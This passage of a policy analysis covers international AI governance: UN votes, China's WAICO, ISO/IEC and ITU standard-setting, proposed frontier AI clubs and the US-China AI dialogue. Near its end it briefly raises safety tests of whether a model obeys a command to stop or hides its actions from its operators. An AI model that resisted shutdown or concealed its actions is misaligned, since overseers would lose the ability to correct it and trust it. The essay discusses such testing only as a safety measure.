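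Researchers could not place 193 states reliably from AI votes alone. A resolution that passes without a vote gives the model no data, and one that passes by 167 to 5 gives it very little. Interests other than AI clearly influenced the remaining votes, on nuclear command systems and the Russian draft.

The method is more useful for checking how well older alignments explain a vote on AI. A researcher could estimate each state's position from votes on other subjects, use it to predict the vote on the Russian draft, and see which states departed from the prediction. If WAICO members supported the draft more often than non-members with similar positions, membership would help predict votes even after accounting for states' general attitude to the United States. India and Qatar would be interesting cases, because both voted for the draft days after joining the United States in an agreement to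 protect AI supply chains. But India often votes differently from the United States at the UN, so its vote may have been predictable.

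## Can excluded states set the rules through technical standards bodies?

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product works or how an organisation does a task. The main international bodies that write formal standards for AI include the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). China and Russia are not part of the Hiroshima process, but they are members of all three bodies, as is the United States. Membership is therefore not much of an obstacle, but most states outside the Western arrangements lack both experts who can spend years on a draft and products that other countries already use.

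### Who votes on a standard

Governments are the members of the ITU, though companies can join its technical work as "Sector Members". A study group drafts each standard, which the ITU calls a Recommendation. The ITU's rules of procedure (ITU, 2024) provide two routes to approval. A text with policy or regulatory implications normally takes the traditional route, in which only governments can reply to a formal consultation. The draft goes to the study group's meeting for approval if at least 70% of the replies that take a position support it, or if nobody replies. If only 20 governments took a position, the support of 14 would be enough. Approval at the meeting must be unopposed, so a single government can still block the draft.

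Other drafts take a faster route. Governments and member companies normally have four weeks to comment, as ITU's *About AAP* explains, and a draft that attracts no substantial comments passes without a formal consultation of governments. Recommendations have the same status whichever route they take, so a company with a draft on camera networks, for example, has good reason to present it as purely technical.

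ISO and the IEC have one member per country, a national standards body. China's is a government agency, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit. The experts who write a draft act independently, according to ISO, but the national bodies vote on it. A committee's "participating" members must vote on its drafts, and ISO's other full members can choose to. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

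These thresholds make it much easier to block a standard than to write one. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If only the 49 voted, a draft would need 33 votes in favour, and 13 against would defeat it.

WAICO has enough members for such a coalition, but many may not take part in this work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 28 participating national bodies at a May 2024 meeting of SC 42's parent committee. Seven were from countries that later signed the WAICO agreement: Belarus, Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Seven votes out of 28 is exactly a quarter, one too few to block a draft.

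### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably SC 42's best-known standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its development or use of AI, but does not test how well a model performs.

SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in Tokyo in October 2019, approved a study of the case for it in April 2020, and approved the project plan that October, according to the committee history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). A working group then drafted the text. A proposal can become a project only if most participating members support it and at least five of them supply experts.

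National bodies considered the full draft around the end of 2022, and the British public could comment until 2 January 2023 (AI Standards Hub, 2022). An approved draft can go straight to publication unless the committee's leaders add a final vote (ISO, 2020). This standard had a final draft, dated 22 September 2023 in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December, a little over four years after the Tokyo meeting.

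A national body can object to a clause at the final stages, but by then other people have written it. To influence the text, a country needs an expert who attends meetings for several years, usually paid for by an employer with a commercial interest in the result. Few countries even vote on drafts. Only 35 voted on the draft of SC 42's AI terminology standard, though every full ISO member could have, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022).

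### Why companies follow voluntary standards

A customer can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't follow ISO/IEC 42001, even though no law requires companies to follow it. A ministry can write a standard into a tender, which excludes every bidder that doesn't meet it. Small ministries are especially likely to copy an existing standard because they lack the expertise to write their own requirements.

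Certification makes it easier for buyers to hold suppliers to a standard. In July 2025 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A bank can now ask its AI suppliers for a certificate instead of inspecting them itself. Countries with no accredited auditors may have to pay foreign ones.

Trade law adds pressure on governments. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that insists on a different national standard therefore risks a trade dispute. But the agreement covers goods, so it has much less force over AI sold as an online service.

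Under WTO rules, a standard can count as international even if it comes from a body other than ISO, the IEC or the ITU. WTO members agreed on six principles for judging whether a standard qualifies, which ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists as transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and a development dimension. A WAICO standard could in principle qualify, but WAICO would have to let national bodies from outside its membership take part on fair terms, which would weaken China's control over the result.

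Companies also want their own technology in a standard because they can earn royalties on it. The ITU asks participants to declare from the outset any patents that a Recommendation might require. China, like other participants, therefore has a partly commercial interest in standards.

### Three Chinese proposals

In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi. It disclosed the encryption method only to selected Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with those companies. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American objections, then submitted WAPI to ISO and the IEC. WAPI competed there with a security standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that manufacturers were already using. In March 2006 the national bodies that vote in ISO and the IEC approved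 the IEEE standard and rejected WAPI.

China accused the IEEE of unfair lobbying and later tried again to get WAPI approved as an international standard, but that attempt also failed. WAPI survived inside China, where regulators for a time expected phones with Wi-Fi to support it too. Foreign companies, including Apple, added it to the phones they sold there. China's large market gave it enough leverage to get companies to support a second standard in China, but not to get other countries to adopt it.

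In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the ITU. It noted that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, objected that some drafts went beyond technical detail into how the systems should be used, and that hardly any human rights specialists attended the meetings. The ITU had already approved Recommendations on video surveillance, including one on "intelligent" systems in 2015. Because the newspaper's report concerned drafts, it is evidence of what the Chinese companies wanted, not of how much the ITU later adopted.

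In September 2019, Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a new basic protocol for the internet. Huawei argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need it. Critics feared that the design would give governments and network operators more control over users. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open group of engineers that maintains the existing protocols, saw no need for a replacement, and several Western governments opposed the plan.

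The ITU did not adopt New IP, even though its secretary-general at the time, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese. The proposal's sponsors, like the majority at the 2012 Dubai conference, were asking people to leave a network that already connected them to everyone else.

WAPI and New IP both had to replace technology already used worldwide. The surveillance drafts had a better chance because their field had fewer established international standards and fewer opponents attended the meetings. Much of AI still has few established international standards. SC 42 has new projects on reporting AI incidents, testing AI systems and handling the risks of generative AI, and the first workable text on any of these subjects may be hard to replace later.

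### Who leads the work on AI

Americans hold the two central posts in SC 42, and China has only one of the 19 offices listed in September 2025, even though the parent committee proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok and SC 42 first met in Beijing, in April 2018.

| National body | Posts in SC 42 | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, data, and financial systems (shared) |
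| Ireland | 4 | Foundational standards, trustworthiness (two posts), and financial systems (shared) |
| Japan | 3 | Use cases (two posts) and health |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Testing |
| China | 1 | Computational approaches |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | Joint groups on certification schemes, language processing and functional safety |

The Chinese-led group works on measuring AI performance, training models efficiently and making them smaller. Its long-term list includes a possible project on artificial general intelligence. These subjects matter to Chinese developers, but most questions about rights and accountability arise in the groups on trustworthiness and management systems, which have Irish convenors.

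Editors, who manage the wording of each draft, were also spread across several countries in October 2020. Of the 11 reappointments that ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists, four went to editors from the United Kingdom, two each to editors from France and Germany, and one each to editors from China, India and Japan. None went to an American. That list is now old, and the 2025 plan doesn't identify the countries that proposed the committee's 61 active projects, so neither document shows who has the most influence over the texts.

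American leadership is likely to continue for some time. SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. ISO (2026) has also appointed Laura Lindsay, an American nominee, to chair the parent committee from 2027 to 2029. In the same resolutions, ISO appointed nominees from China and Iran to chair other committees, so political rivalry has not kept either country out of ISO's leadership.

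### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats standards as part of the competition with China and objects to Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Basu notes that the plan also aims to promote American standards through American infrastructure. Washington has not treated SC 42 the way it treats the UN's Panel and Dialogue, perhaps because companies do much of the subcommittee's work and an American chairs it.

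Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a European standard formally recognised for the purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, reports that many of the European standards that could support the Act were adopted from ISO and IEC texts. A company selling in Europe may therefore follow a specification that Chinese experts helped to write.

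European standards bodies do not always adopt international standards, however. In October 2025 they released a separate quality-management standard for comment because ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the EU AI Act closely enough. The Act addresses the risks that particular systems pose to people's safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations set more of the objectives themselves. Here European law differs from an international standard, rather than China from the West.

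China has kept working in the existing standards bodies while building its own organization, WAICO. It hosted the parent committee's meeting in Chengdu in November 2025, eight months before WAICO was founded. WAICO's stated functions include bringing members' technical standards closer together. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it is a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, because cooperation on standards is only one of its pillars. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 expects its influence to come from training officials and building networks, which could gradually determine what governments regard as good practice.

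WAICO might achieve more by submitting proposals to SC 42 than by competing with it. The OECD, which is not a national standards body, has already done this as a liaison organisation, and one of its proposals is now an SC 42 project. WAICO could seek the same status, or its members could submit a common draft through their national bodies. Either way, the draft would need votes from countries outside WAICO, so its drafters would probably choose moderate wording.

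### Standards that come with the equipment

A product can set a de facto standard without a vote in any committee. If a city buys a Chinese platform to manage its cameras, the next cameras it buys must work with that platform, whatever standards the ITU has approved. The supplier can also change the de facto standard without asking the city.

In Basu's account, China relied mainly on this kind of influence before it turned to diplomacy over norms. Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and Basu thinks this gives Beijing leverage over the standards those systems follow. The leverage is plausible but hard to measure. It depends on how much customers would have to spend to switch suppliers, and Basu gives no figures for that.

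AI models can also spread norms. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use the model. Blablová likewise expects standards to spread more through countries building Chinese models into their systems than through documents. This influence is weaker with open-weight models than with cameras or telecoms equipment, because users can retrain or replace the models. Blablová adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO promoted rigorous safety testing, the spread of Chinese models would be less risky.

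Low profits may also limit how long China can spread standards this way. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, sees a coherent strategy to make open-weight models the global default. But free weights and fierce competition leave Chinese developers with little profit, and she doubts they can all afford to keep competing.

The United States uses the same method. At the New Delhi summit, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said Washington wanted the world to use American technology "from the bottom up", beginning with chips. American companies have also set some de facto standards that their Chinese competitors follow. DeepSeek designed its service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so customers can switch to it with few changes to their software. Alibaba and Baidu support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect models to outside data and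 tools.

### Are two incompatible systems emerging?

China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard and still takes part in the shared committees, which suggests that standards are not dividing into two camps. SC 42 had 31 participating members in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, and 49 in September 2025. American and Chinese experts attended the committee throughout a period when relations between their governments deteriorated badly.

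Companies have a strong reason to prefer shared standards, since each extra standard means another version of the product. In mobile networks, China gained much more influence by contributing to shared standards than it had by owning a separate one. It developed its own third-generation standard, TD-SCDMA, which hardly any other country used. Chinese companies later helped write the common standards for 4G and 5G, and Huawei now earns royalties from its patents in them.

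When the United States restricted Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could lawfully discuss technology with it in standards meetings, and some held back. The Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020 so that they could take part, because their silence was giving Huawei more influence over the standards.

The best evidence of a technical split comes from chips. American export controls give Chinese developers a reason to write their software for Huawei's chips first, and that software does not transfer easily to Nvidia's. The split results from these controls, not from a standards committee's decision, so a committee could not easily repair it.

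Developing countries are said to gain most if China opens up standard-setting, but so far they play a small part in it. SC 42 reports that a third of its members, or about 25 national bodies, represent developing countries. That is about one in five of the roughly 130 developing countries, and the 25 probably include China and India. China and South Africa are the only developing countries with posts in the 2025 list. At the parent committee's meeting in May 2024, South Africa and Zimbabwe were the only African countries among the participating members.

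Many countries are absent because a ministry with two AI specialists can usually do more good by having them write a careful tender than by sending one to meetings for four years. The ministry can benefit from a common standard without helping to write it, since compatible products are cheaper and easier to replace. But if Chinese or American companies write the standard, they will tend to meet its requirements first, and the ministry will have had no chance to object to a clause that suits those companies better than its citizens. WAICO's training places might help if some went to people who then represented their countries in SC 42 or the ITU.

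## Would an exclusive frontier club split AI governance into camps?

American and Chinese experts still write AI standards in the same committees, and many governments buy technology from both countries. A frontier club would strain those ties more than Pax Silica or WAICO has, because its members would decide who may build the most capable systems. The effect would depend mainly on whether China belonged. A club without China would leave out a state that already makes advanced models and has founded its own AI organisation. If the United States and China led the club together, it would have no comparable rival today, but it would exclude nearly every other government.

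### Four designs

Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in 2024. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes a passage in which the coalition seeks "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. Under the more detailed proposal in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit other states that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. China could hardly meet those standards without changing how it governs. The United Arab Emirates' position is less clear, since it is not a democracy but belongs to Pax Silica's inner group.

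Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single multinational laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would run it together and ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else. The ban would exclude private developers as well as non-member governments, so an American company could lose the right to build frontier models even if the United States were a founding member.

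*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, instead of companies or projects, by checking whether their rules on civilian AI met international standards. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and restrict exports of specialised chips to them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start the organisation and that the trade limits would give others a reason to join. They leave out military and intelligence systems, which they think need different rules.

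Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed in 2025 that the United States and China lead an agreement to track AI chips and limit the computing power used to train models. Their version would halt the most dangerous development, though a milder one would let developers continue under licence.

| Design | Who would write the rules | Whom it would leave out | Main pressure on outsiders |
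|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Like-minded democracies | China, Russia and others that fail its political standards | No chips or chipmaking equipment |
| Single multinational laboratory | Its member states | Non-members and private developers | A ban on competing projects |
| Jurisdictional certification | A few founding states at first | States whose AI rules fall short | Limits on imports and exports |
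| Agreement led by the US and China | Mainly Washington and Beijing | Nearly everyone else, at least from the drafting | Limits on chips and large training runs |

Certification is the only one of the four that judges a state by its AI rules alone, so an excluded government would know what to change. It could still be unfair to poor countries, which might fail because they could not afford a competent regulator.

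The Financial Action Task Force, one of Trager and colleagues' models, shows that such a body need not provoke a rival. It has about 40 members but judges the money-laundering controls of some 200 jurisdictions, most of which have no vote in it. A poor rating can make foreign banks wary of a country, yet no group of criticised states has founded a competing body, probably because none of them could offer an alternative to the main financial centres. China, the state best able to sponsor a rival, is also a member. The case therefore supports a certification scheme that includes China much better than one that excludes it.

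### With China or without it

A club without China would meet most of the conditions for a rival body from the earlier decision example. China has an alternative in its own models and chips. It can pay for a new organisation and has already founded one, WAICO. It would also see little chance of reforming a club whose purpose was to keep ahead of it. WAICO has made no rules so far, but if the club denied China technology, Beijing would have a strong reason to turn WAICO into a real competitor, and other excluded states would have a reason to help.

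A club that included both the United States and China would leave excluded states without an obvious sponsor for a rival bloc, since no other state has comparable computing power. But the club could still break up, because either power could leave and lead a bloc of its own. If Washington suspected Beijing of secretly training a forbidden model, it could rebuild its own coalition in months, and Beijing could do the same with WAICO.

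The other 191 UN members would have some leverage too. Developers can put data centres almost anywhere, so enforcing a limit on training would require the host governments' help. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain, so tracking chips from the factory would require their cooperation. States without such assets could refuse to enforce rules they had not helped to write. Their leverage may also grow, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A country that could not build a dangerous system when the club was founded might be able to build one later.

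If the club excludes China, the main danger is that a second camp builds what the club forbids. If it includes both the United States and China, the main danger is that many governments gradually stop complying, and the two leaders might also use safety rules to protect their own companies. For someone worried mainly about catastrophic accidents, the joint club's risks look easier to manage, because any violators would be far behind the leaders at first. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta might reasonably consider the joint club worse, since it could no longer play one power off against the other.

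### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments are nowhere near founding such a club, but they have begun to talk regularly. Under President Biden, they agreed that only humans would control nuclear weapons but held just one official dialogue on AI, in Switzerland, according to *Before parity*, an essay on American AI strategy. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed plans for a new dialogue. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both sides were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

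In September, when Xi visited Washington, the US and China formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an "incident". The term might cover a cyberattack by an AI agent or a failed safety test inside a company, and it is much harder to get a rival to report a failed test.

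Washington also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Earlier that month, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause in AI development because China would not pause either. He may be right, but China could use the same argument, and a dialogue is one of the few ways to find out whether each would pause if the other did.

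On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned the incident channel again but did not say whether it was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted.

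Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main addition was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent explained the next day in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave two versions of it: that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. China's official account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in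 practice.

In November the two governments agreed on a principle for military AI and a list of subjects to discuss, but not on limits to training or on inspections. Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week, which shows that the two can cooperate on risk while competing over technology. The incident channel could still be valuable if it starts to work, because warnings are among the first things a split would threaten.

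### How a split would affect safety

If one camp required expensive safety tests and the other did not, some developers would have a reason to move to the second. Shipowners have long registered ships in countries with lighter rules. A frontier laboratory is harder to move than a ship's registration, because it needs specialised staff, huge amounts of power and a government willing to let the technology leave. Smaller developers that start from open-weight models could move much more easily. Trager and colleagues' import ban is meant to reduce the incentive to move, since a company that left would lose customers in the certified states, but with two large camps it would still have customers in the other one.

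Inspections would then become harder, because inspectors need legal permission to enter a data centre and a rival government is unlikely to grant it to an official from a club that excluded it. Separate hardware would add a technical problem, since a monitoring system designed for Nvidia's chips would not necessarily work on Huawei's. Even if the camps later agreed to inspections, engineers might have to develop and test the tools twice.

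Losing incident reports might do the most immediate damage. Developers in both countries use similar training methods, so a failure in one laboratory is a useful warning to the others. But a report also reveals what a system can do and where its defences are weak. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep this information private, and a split would add national security reasons. The second camp might then repeat an accident that the first already knew how to prevent.

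People disagree more about whether a split would also speed up the race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and lead it to arm in response. Chip controls fit this description fairly well. Washington presents them as a precaution, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China down and invests more in its own chips. Tegmark goes further and argues that the coalition strategy is against American interests, because neither country would control the machines such a race produced.

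A serious reply is that a large lead gives the leading camp time to be careful. A camp two years ahead can spend six months testing a model and still be first. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it. As an American developer, Anthropic would benefit from the policy, but the logic is sound as far as it goes.

The leading camp may not know how far ahead it is. Suppose it thinks its lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months. Six months of testing would then carry a 50% chance of losing first place. If inspections showed that the lead was at least eight months, the camp could do the same tests without that risk. Inspections could also show a lead of only two months, which would increase the pressure to rush. But a camp that cannot inspect its rival's laboratories has to plan for the smaller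 lead anyway, and a split makes inspections harder.

### Why the break may be incomplete

García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, expects a real division in hardware but a porous one in software. She points to the spread of open-weight models and to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs and leaves little trace.

Two other considerations count against a complete split. The American camp still relies on China for refined minerals, so neither side can yet build its whole supply chain alone. Both governments also seem worried about accidents and misuse. At WAICO's launch, Xi called for monitoring and emergency response systems, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But Chatham House also points out that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies, so the two powers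 could agree that AI must stay under human control and still disagree about who should exercise it.

Because software crosses borders easily, a country outside an American-led club can still get capable models. This gives the club less leverage over it and also helps a second camp to form. Chatham House reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, just before the Shanghai conference in July. It ranked third on one performance index, behind two of Anthropic's models, and costs much less to run than the leading American ones. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models were approaching one billion. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download the same model many times, but the figure suggests that a Chinese-led camp would start with many users.

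Governments still need hardware to run models with open weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Holding them takes at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and serving many users would take many more. The strength of a Chinese-led camp therefore depends a good deal on how many chips China can make and spare for other countries.

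The evidence on this is mixed. Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Business Standard agrees that China trails but reports that it has been closing the gap. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. This is in some tension with his view that China is far behind. China may think its own chips are nearly good enough, or its government may be willing to accept worse ones for a while to support its industry. Either would weaken the American threat to withhold chips.

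### When penalties attract members

Amodei wants membership to become more attractive over time and staying outside less so. The economist William Nordhaus studied the same idea for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries benefit when others cut emissions, so each has a reason to let the others pay. In his proposal, club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus modelled the choices of 15 regions and found that without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent attracted most regions, but at $100 a tonne, when joining cost more, even a 10% tariff fell well short of full participation.

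Nordhaus's climate club has some advantages that a frontier AI club would lack. Any country can join by adopting the carbon price, whatever its political system. The tariff tends to benefit the countries that impose it, so they have a reason to keep it, while a chip ban costs the members' own companies sales. Nordhaus also assumed there would be only one club, and wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against its tariffs. States excluded from an AI club can retaliate, as China did with rare earths, and they may be able to buy from a rival.

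A small calculation shows how much the rival matters. Let *P* be what a state would lose if the club denied it technology, *C* the cost of meeting the club's conditions, and *s* the share of the loss that a rival could replace. Assuming the club offers nothing else, the state joins if

*P* × (1 − *s*) > *C*.

Suppose the penalty for staying out, *P*, is 10 and the burden of joining, *C*, is 6. With no rival, the state joins. If a rival can replace half of what the club withholds, the penalty falls to 5 and the state stays out. The club could then raise *P* above 12 or reduce *C* below 5. Reducing *C* is often easier, since the club could, for example, drop a condition that has little to do with safety.

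A frontier club's penalty may also weaken itself, because withholding chips gives China more reason to make its own, and *s* rises. How much this matters depends on how soon extremely powerful AI arrives. Amodei thinks it is probably a year or two away if current trends continue. If so, a chip ban could work for as long as it was needed, and its later effects would matter much less. If progress takes ten or fifteen years, the ban will probably have helped create a competitor that the club can no longer influence. Some of the disagreement between Amodei and his critics may therefore be more about forecasts than about international relations.

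### A central body or several

An alternative to any of these clubs would be one organisation for all countries. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the case for this using the history of trade and environmental agreements. A central body can save money, which helps poor countries that cannot attend many meetings, and it can stop different organisations from working against each other. For instance, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs, chemicals that spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this.

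But central bodies are slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central bodies also have to choose between what Cihon and colleagues call breadth and depth. An organisation with strict rules will probably have to restrict its membership, and one that admits everyone will probably have to weaken its rules. A frontier club chooses depth, while the UN's Dialogue chooses breadth. Combining the two too early could lock in a badly designed institution that blocks better ones, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

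Forum shopping can get round a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process and won a ban elsewhere. It can also produce weak agreements that the most important states ignore. In an early case involving AI, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019. The panel's supporters moved the negotiations to the OECD, and the result was the Global Partnership on AI, but China has never belonged to it.

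The paper is from 2020, before either camp had its own organisation, and its evidence consists of analogies. Trade and climate agreements rarely have to prevent a single catastrophic mistake, so slow, partial success is worth more there than it might be in AI. But the paper also suggests that governments could put separate problems into separate agreements, so that powerful states can join some without accepting a whole package. That suggestion has aged well, since the American and Chinese talks already work somewhat like this, covering incidents, testing and military use but not chips.

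### Ways to limit the damage

A club could easily publish entry criteria, which would show outsiders that membership did not depend simply on friendship with Washington. Pax Silica has no published criteria. But criteria reduce a state's incentive to build a rival club only if that state could meet them. Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression, which is a defensible condition for sharing weapons or chips but makes less sense for sharing accident reports. A club could use two sets of criteria, so that a state with good safety practices received warnings and test methods even if its political system disqualified it from receiving the most sensitive technology. China would still object to the chip ban, but it would risk losing those warnings and test methods if it ended cooperation on safety.

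Sharing the benefits of AI would matter more to states that have no hope of building frontier models. Amodei mentions faster approval of new medicines and help for developing countries. A club that hands over a model's weights can no longer control their use, but it can withdraw remote access, as Washington did in June with two of Anthropic's models. A guaranteed notice period, or computing centres on the recipient's territory, would make a promise of remote access more credible.

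A commentary from LawAI considers sharing between the leaders. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so if the United States and China gave each other their best models, neither could gain a decisive advantage by being first. The commentary reasonably calls a simple commitment of this kind "naive", since neither side could be sure that the other had handed over its best model, and every extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Even with the same models, the two countries would not be equally powerful, because the United States has about five times as much capacity in the largest supercomputers as China and could run roughly five times as many copies.

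Observer seats are the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. WAICO and Pax Silica both allow observers, so each could invite governments from the other side. Observers could correct false rumours about a club's plans and learn how its rules worked in case their governments joined later. But they would have no vote, and members would hold the most sensitive discussions in closed meetings.

Mutual recognition of evaluations, in which each camp accepts the results of safety tests carried out in the other, would do more to protect safety. Aviation authorities often accept each other's aircraft certificates in this way. The camps would first have to agree on what the tests measure and trust the people who run them. That is difficult for tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the tests contain dangerous information and a high score reveals a military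 capability. Tests of whether a model obeys a command to stop, or hides its actions from its operators, reveal less and would be a better place to start.

Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could lead in this direction. The Center for American Progress has suggested a working group on testing and a joint definition of the security threats that would justify slowing down. Small countries that cannot test frontier models themselves would also benefit, because they could rely on an evaluation that both camps accepted, whichever camp's model they bought.
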